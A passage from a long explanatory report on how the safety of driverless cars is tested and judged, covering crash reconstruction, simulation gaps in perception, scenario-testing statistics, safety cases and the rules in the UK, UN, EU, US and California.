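Another way to choose scenarios is to reconstruct real crashes. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human road users in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided 100% of the simulated crashes when it replaced the initiator, the driver whose actions led to the crash, and 82% when it replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else.

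The perfect score is less surprising given that a car that obeys red lights and speed limits will avoid many such crashes without having to react quickly. The 82% is a better measure of emergency responses. Neither figure is a crash rate, since the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. It can't include a crash caused by a fault peculiar to the software, such as driving into a flooded road that a person would have avoided.

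The reconstructions also require an assumption about perception. No Waymo car was present, so there are no lidar or camera recordings to show what it would have detected. A simulation has to generate artificial sensor data or assume when the software would have detected the other road user. Suppose the responder is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and has 35 metres in which to stop. If it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it stops with about 6 metres to spare. If it detects the hazard half a second late, the collision occurs at about 7 metres per second (16 mph). Repeating each reconstruction with a range of detection delays would show how much the result depends on quick perception.

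Waymo's collision-avoidance tests compare its software with NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, in simulated conflicts. Both the software and the model need a realistic view of the scene. If a simulator gave the software exact positions from the start, including those of people still hidden behind a van, it would win partly because it had information no real sensor could provide. Even if the simulator hid those people, giving the software the true position of everyone in view would leave out late and missed detections, so a win would be evidence of good planning but not of good perception.

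Companies can also replay close calls from their own fleets, for which they have sensor recordings. But as Salako and Muhammad point out, if the car brakes and there is no crash, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other people might have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

### What simulation leaves out of perception

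Giving the planner true positions separates planning faults from perception faults, as the Autoware pedestrian test does, but it also leaves out perception, the component whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Liu and colleagues gave the planner true positions both in simulation and on a track, where they drove a real car running Autoware among virtual vehicles. They define behavioural safety in terms of the decisions made by a car that is otherwise working properly, so a car could do well in their test and still fail to recognise people carrying large boards.

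Running the perception software in the simulator doesn't fully solve this, because the scenarios leave out properties that affect detection. The Michigan test defines each case by the pedestrian's distance and speed. Those are the right quantities for a planner, but a detector may also respond to clothing, posture, background and light. Ten such properties with only five values each would give nearly 10 million combinations for every pairing of distance and speed.

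Liu and colleagues' confidence calculation assumes that a car that passes one test would also pass others with similar parameter values. That is often reasonable for braking, since a pedestrian 21 metres away is much like one 20 metres away. But two people at the same distance and speed can be quite different inputs to a detector if one is wearing an inflatable costume.

A physical track test avoids the problem of artificial sensor data. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software, which used the car's own cameras to respond to a dummy child and a dummy vehicle on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases, five with each dummy. After five passes in five cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and each set of five used a single dummy in favourable conditions. The researchers intended only to show that outsiders could run such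 a test.

#### Artificial sensor data

Simulators can render camera images and lidar data. O'Kelly and colleagues did this with a video-game engine, and one of the driving systems they tested used the rendered images to steer and brake. These runs were about 15 times slower than those without images, but they tested the whole system and so could reveal faults that appear only when its parts work together.

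More recent options include drawing virtual cars into the live camera image of a real car on a test track, which the Michigan facility can do. For fully simulated sensor data, Liu and colleagues point to two NVIDIA software packages, Omniverse and Cosmos, and to world models, which learn from recordings how scenes look and change. They name two main gaps between simulation and reality, the behaviour of simulated people and the fidelity of simulated sensor data, but they don't measure the latter.

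For the lidar detector approaching a stopped car, a slightly lower miss rate cut the estimated crash risk roughly fortyfold. If rendered data were easier for the detector than real data by that much, the simulation would underestimate the risk by about the same factor. If electric scooters were missing from the training data of both the detector and a learned simulator, the simulator would also have no basis for generating the scooter scenes on which the detector most needs testing.

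Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator, and comparing the detector's errors on both. They can also skip rendering and add the errors measured on real recordings to the true positions of simulated objects. This tests how the planner handles late and missed detections with little computation. However, the added errors must cluster as real ones do, or the simulation will almost never include a pedestrian whom the detector misses for the car's whole approach.

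#### How close is close enough

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a simulator should be shown, with a stated level of confidence, to give a failure rate within a chosen margin of the rate on the road. In its invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (about 2.3%). With a margin of 2 percentage points, the simulator reaches only 83% confidence and fails, but after some improvements it passes at 95%.

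The example then adds 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a rate of 2.8% and an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are still compatible with a rate on the road from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

For crashes, which are far rarer than near misses, the comparison would be weaker still. Both the road sample and the simulation might contain none, and 500 scenarios without a crash rule out only rates above 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that similar rates can hide different failures. A detector might miss people at dusk on the road but in heavy rain in the simulator, and still have the same miss rate in both. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about how developers built the simulator, including its physical models, as well as matching statistics.

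### Whether scenario testing has a statistical foundation

Zhao and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the conservative Bayesian method for road miles, argue more broadly that current scenario testing has no sound rule for when to stop. Companies favour it because it is cheaper and safer than driving billions of miles. But a team might test every category on its list and still not know the car's crash rate, because coverage measures which situations the team has tried, not how often the car will fail on the road.

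They also question the common belief that scenario testing is always better at making a car safer. Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades. One study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults would improve reliability less than fixing one that caused a failure every few years.

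An example based on their model shows that either answer is possible. Suppose a car fails in 1% of roundabout scenarios and nowhere else. A company can run 10,000 tests. It can sample situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road, or divide the tests equally among 100 types of situation, one of which is roundabouts.

| | Roundabouts are 0.1% of situations | Roundabouts are 10% of situations |
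|---|---|---|
| Failures per million situations on the road | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that random sampling finds the fault | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that equal testing finds the fault | 63% | 63% |

Equal testing is much better at finding the rare fault, but it has a 37% chance of missing the fault that does a hundred times as much harm. In the model, engineers fix a fault completely once they find it, without causing another. A company could combine the two approaches, or give more tests to types that are common or dangerous, but it would again need to know how common each type is.

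Importance sampling addresses part of this criticism because it can produce a crash rate with error bars, which gives testers a basis for deciding when to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues accept it as a way to estimate risk within one type of scenario, but they object that most statistical work does not go on to cover the whole ODD. The Michigan tests go further by simulating complete laps with intersections and roundabouts, although the simulated ODD is a small test track in daylight and good weather, and perception is switched off.

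O'Kelly and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that the search can still find dangerous situations efficiently even if the model of traffic is inaccurate. That is a good reason to use simulation for debugging, but it doesn't validate the crash rate, which they say is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated from data.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing, in work funded by the car supplier Continental. They found that every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also cite a draft international standard suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. They add that deriving the requirement for higher levels of automation in the same way as for Level 2 would give a distance too long to drive.

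## Safety cases and the legal tests for release

Road miles, scenario tests and detector scores each cover only part of the risk, so someone has to decide when the combined evidence is good enough to let a car drive unsupervised. Engineers and lawmakers use three main criteria for that decision:

- **Positive risk balance:** the fleet does less harm overall than human drivers would over the same miles.
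- **Absence of unreasonable risk:** no remaining risk is unacceptable, given what the developer knows and could do about it.
- **Careful and competent driving:** in each situation, the car drives at least as well as a careful and competent person would.

### One fleet, three verdicts

A fleet can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose an invented fleet covers a distance over which human drivers would have killed 100 people:

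| Deaths | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Deaths in vehicles fall because the cars never speed or run red lights, but pedestrian deaths rise because the detector often misses people pushing handcarts. Of the 30 pedestrians killed, 15 were pushing handcarts in plain view.

The fleet has a positive risk balance because it halves total deaths. It fails the careful and competent standard because an attentive driver would have seen those 15 people and stopped. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on facts that are not in the table. If the company learned of the fault after the first death and could have fixed it within a month, the later deaths are very hard to defend.

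Now suppose that the detector works well, and the extra pedestrians died because they didn't hear the electric cars coming and stepped out too close for any driver to stop. The driving is careful and competent, and total deaths are still halved. But if a louder warning sound would have saved most of those pedestrians, the company has left an unreasonable risk in place.

A fleet can also drive competently and still make the roads more dangerous, if it draws passengers away from trains and so adds traffic.

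Nobody could fill in this table before release, so the release decision has to rest on a prediction. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cover about 9.2 billion miles for every 100 deaths. Waymo would need 46 years to drive that far at its early-2026 pace.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case sets out a prediction about safety so that others can check it. It starts with a claim, such as "missed pedestrians will cause less than one serious injury per 100 million miles". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A good safety case also records the doubts that could defeat each step, which engineers call defeaters.

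For pedestrian detection, the smaller claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Can engineers specify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of dangerous situations is complete enough | Crash records and fleet logs | Situations nobody has met | No |
| In each situation, the car can still stop if it detects the person by a stated time | Braking calculations and track tests | Worn tyres or ice | Yes |
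| The detector meets that time limit | Labelled recordings | The recordings may lack some kinds of pedestrian | Only in part |
| Its misses don't cluster on particular people | Separate results for each group | Groups nobody thought to separate | No |
| A second sensor check catches most of the misses | Tests of both channels on the same scenes | Both may fail together | Only in part |

The second claim resembles those made in conventional engineering. The first and fourth depend on lists that nobody can complete, so evidence can reduce doubt about them but not remove it.

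Suppose the company estimates that the situations on its list will cause 0.4 serious injuries per 100 million miles, which leaves at most 0.6 for unlisted situations. If the fleet has driven 50 million miles without a serious injury from an unlisted situation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, ten times the permitted rate. The company therefore needs another argument that the rate is low enough, such as evidence that the detector generalises to kinds of pedestrian that engineers deliberately left out of its training.

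Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

Where a doubt remains, the company can choose a measurement that would reveal the problem early, such as how often the car first detects a pedestrian too late to stop comfortably. A rise in that number would show that the third claim was failing, possibly before anyone was hurt. But the count excludes pedestrians the car never detects, so the company also needs to search its recordings with a different detector.

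### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The developer must address each item in long lists of hazards and topics or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements such as the number of late detections. It sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require a comparison with human drivers. The lists make it harder to overlook a known problem, but they can't include problems that nobody had thought of when the lists were written.

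ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from the needs of the whole vehicle, set requirements for the training and test data, analyse how the component can fail, and keep monitoring it after release. They must also argue that all this is sufficient. For a pedestrian detector, that includes arguing that the data cover enough kinds of pedestrian, even though there is no specification to check that coverage against.

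ISO 21448 sorts situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe. Under the standard, the developer also chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and derives validation targets from it. Suppose the criterion is one serious injury in 100 million miles, and the hazardous behaviour is driving over a crossing without giving way. If someone is on the crossing in one in ten of these failures, can't get clear in one in five of those cases, and is seriously injured in half of those, then one failure in 100 causes a serious injury. The car can therefore fail up to once in a million miles and still meet the criterion, and a test of 3 million miles without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence.

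Testing for the injury directly would take 300 million miles. The reduction in test miles depends on the three probabilities, and it disappears if, for example, the car fails mainly when a crossing is crowded.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* sets out the company's approach. The top-level claim of its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, so Waymo doesn't treat a favourable crash comparison as sufficient. The paper divides hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its components, the car's behaviour on the road, and the running of the service. A failed sensor belongs to the first layer, a late reaction to a pedestrian to the second, and a remote assistant's wrong answer could fall in the third. The paper also describes a review of whether the argument and its evidence are credible.

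Outsiders can read Waymo's method and check some of the inputs. The company publishes its crash counts, its mileage by location, and papers on its human benchmarks and its NIEON driver model. It doesn't publish the completed safety case for a particular software release, so outsiders can't see how often its detector misses pedestrians, which groups it misses most, what limits a release had to meet, or which doubts reviewers left unresolved.

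A company has legitimate reasons to keep some test scenes and system designs private, since they are valuable to competitors. An independent assessor could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the assessor's judgement. The published material is enough to test whether the fleet has had fewer crashes than human drivers, but not whether the next version's perception is ready.

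### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman argues that a low average crash rate isn't enough to make a fleet acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which he wrote with the legal scholar William Widen, proposes a broader definition of safety that includes legal and ethical limits on driving.

In a negligence case, a court doesn't excuse a driver for running over someone on a crossing just because that driver has had fewer crashes than average. Koopman thinks a company should owe the same care on each occasion. In the invented fleet, the families of the 15 people with handcarts could reasonably say that saving lives elsewhere doesn't excuse the company.

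A comparison of total deaths also can't show who bears the risk. The hypothetical fleet saves 60 people in vehicles but kills 10 more pedestrians, so passengers get most of the benefit while the extra danger falls on people who never agreed to take part. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift, since its pedestrian injury crashes are 93% below the benchmark, but nobody has similar figures for smaller groups such as wheelchair users.

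There is good reason to expect more of a company than of human drivers when it already knows about a fault. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after the company's update. Human drivers pass them too, so the fleet may have been no worse than local drivers. But Waymo had been told about the problem and could keep all its cars away from school buses until it was fixed, a power no one has over human drivers.

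Withdrawing the hypothetical fleet altogether would save 10 pedestrians, but 60 more people in vehicles would die. Koopman's objection is strongest when a narrower remedy is available, such as keeping the cars out of market streets until engineers have retrained the detector.

### RAND's case for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compares releasing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, early release saved more lives in every future the study modelled, and in some it saved over half a million more.

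The reasoning is simple. People go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers perfect the technology, and vehicles already on the road may also improve faster. A rough example shows which of these effects matters more. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated vehicles would drive 10% of the miles:

- A system that is 10% safer saves 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years.
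- A system that is 90% safer saves 3,600 lives a year.

If early release brings the better system forward by two years, it saves another 7,200 lives, far more than the modest system saves in ten years. But if an early scandal leads to a ban that delays the better system by two years, 7,200 more people die and early release does more harm than good. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much developers learn from public driving and how the public reacts to deaths.

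The 10% policy also requires the early system to be safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so a regulator would have to rely on injury crashes, simulation and the safety case. An error of 10 percentage points in that evidence could mean releasing a system no safer than human drivers. The vehicles must also replace more human driving than they add to traffic.

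Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injury crashes is far larger than 10%, so the argument for release is much easier to make for its service on city streets. RAND's argument matters more for companies without a track record, and for Waymo's expansion onto freeways or into snow.

Kalra and Groves ask whether a country should allow the technology, while Koopman mainly asks what companies owe the people around their cars. A regulator can accept much of both arguments by allowing a fleet that is probably safer overall but restricting it wherever a known fault endangers people.

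### The law in late 2026

Legal systems combine the three criteria differently, and several of the most important rules aren't yet in force:

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Comparison with human drivers | Safety case | Reporting after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, but its safety principles are still a draft | Yes | Yes, through the UN regulation | Yes, with a yearly review |
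| UN regulation | Adopted, expected in force in early 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU regulation of 2022 | In force | One input to the risk limit | Audited safety documents | Yes |
| US federal rules | No performance standard for automated driving | No | No | Crashes and defects |
| California rules | Approved in April 2026 | No | Yes, as a description | Yes, including miles |

#### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), sets the required level of safety at or above that of careful and competent human drivers, but the official text still marks the section as "prospective". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles, which amounts to a positive risk balance.

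The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving vehicles must match careful and competent human drivers but need not exceed them. The department argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk, and that nobody has defined a measurable higher one. Some respondents found the proposal unambitious. In an earlier consultation, 56% supported a competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

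The department wants to test behaviour instead of setting a crash rate. The test's five themes include hazard anticipation, perception and reaction, so it would cover perception explicitly. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

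The department reasons that if each vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, the vehicles will collectively meet that standard and the roads will become safer. This inference is weak for perception, because a short driving test reveals much less about a network than about a person, and a car could pass one yet still fail to detect people with handcarts.

The yearly review partly makes up for this, because the transport secretary must assess how the fleet has performed, including whether it has kept to the principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

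#### United Nations and European Union

On 24 June 2026, countries meeting at the United Nations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The draft regulation that a UN working party adopted in January combines two of the criteria by requiring a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must write a safety case and report on performance after release. They must also have their safety management audited and show that their simulators and other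 test environments are credible (UN News, 2026).

The rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle-rules forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This suits learned perception, because no fixed set of tests can cover every kind of pedestrian. But it leaves a lot to assessors' judgement, and assessors in two countries could disagree about whether the same safety case shows that the unlisted situations are under control.

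EU regulation 2022/1426 has covered fully automated vehicles since 2022. It requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria using crash data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles, where such data exist. It also suggests a limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles, less than half the US rate in 2013. Demonstrating this rate through test driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death, so in practice a manufacturer has to argue in advance that its vehicles will meet it.

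#### United States

US federal law has no general approval step for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which were designed mainly around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet these standards even if its perception is poor.

A company can apply for an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet the standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four possible grounds. One is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption, so the comparison is with other vehicles rather than with careful drivers. Since June 2025, NHTSA has attached operating conditions to exemptions, which it can change as the software develops. It is also proposing to adapt existing standards, such as those for brakes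 and windscreen wipers, to vehicles without manual controls.

In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving itself. Federal law requires such a standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. These conditions are much harder to meet for pedestrian detection than for braking, because an objective test needs a fixed set of dummies, clothes and lighting, and a detector could pass it while missing people who look different. NHTSA could instead regulate the development process, as the UN rules do, but it would have to reconcile that approach with the requirement for objective tests.

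The agency has also withdrawn a possible alternative, its proposed AV STEP programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). AV STEP would have been a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. The US voted for the global technical regulation in June, but it doesn't bind companies until NHTSA makes its own rule.

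For now, federal regulators act mostly after release. A company must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if its fleet has an excellent average record. Koopman takes a similar position on known faults. NHTSA says its follow-up of crash reports led to seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, a count that also covers driver-assistance systems.

#### California

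California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires much more before release. Under its 2026 rules, a company testing ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Driving 50,000 miles reveals little about a driver's crash rate. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash 83% of the time. Drivers with four times that crash rate would still do so 47% of the time.

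The argument for release therefore has to depend mainly on the safety case. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a description of the case covering, among other things, the safety of the intended function and of artificial intelligence. The department can consult outside experts, and it approves the application if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The order doesn't require a comparison with human drivers.

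California's DMV asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the safety case, but not to hand over all of it, because it can be very long and highly technical. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) adds that no single standard covers automated driving, so companies must state which methods they used. California DMV's *Express Terms Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contains a draft definition of a safety case, which suggests describing how the testing covers both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. An official who receives only a description can check whether the company explains how it covers these scenarios, but may struggle to check whether the explanation is right.

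A company needs fresh approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph or change its hours. The order doesn't list new software versions. A company could therefore retrain its whole perception system without a new application if it stayed within the approved conditions, even though its old crash record is least informative after such a change.

California's powers after release are stronger. The police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which officially records dangerous driving even if it didn't cause a crash. The department can restrict a fleet's area, hours, roads or weather, and can suspend vehicles under an open federal recall. It can act immediately against an imminent hazard, but must give 30 days' written notice before acting on some other grounds. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty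 Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxis must also follow separate rules from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new regulations don't change.

### Better data after release

A law that relies on monitoring needs data good enough to show when a fleet is getting worse. IIHS wants the federal system improved for this reason. Teoh, its lead researcher on the Waymo study, says the data collection has to be right to ensure that the present level of safety continues as driverless cars spread. NHTSA is preparing to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation and could use the change to require mileage reports as well, though it has so far declined to.

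California now requires companies to report miles travelled, collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic. If the state publishes those figures in a usable form, researchers could calculate crash rates for more than one company, at least in California. Hard-braking reports could also reveal some cases where a car detected a hazard late but avoided a crash.

Neither system yet collects the time when the car first detected the person or object it hit, which is the most important information for judging perception. The data should exist, because every company applying to deploy in California must certify that its cars record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and it must keep the recording for three years. If crash reports included the time of first detection and any later changes in classification, regulators could separate perception failures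 from planning failures across a fleet, as the NTSB did for the crash in Tempe.
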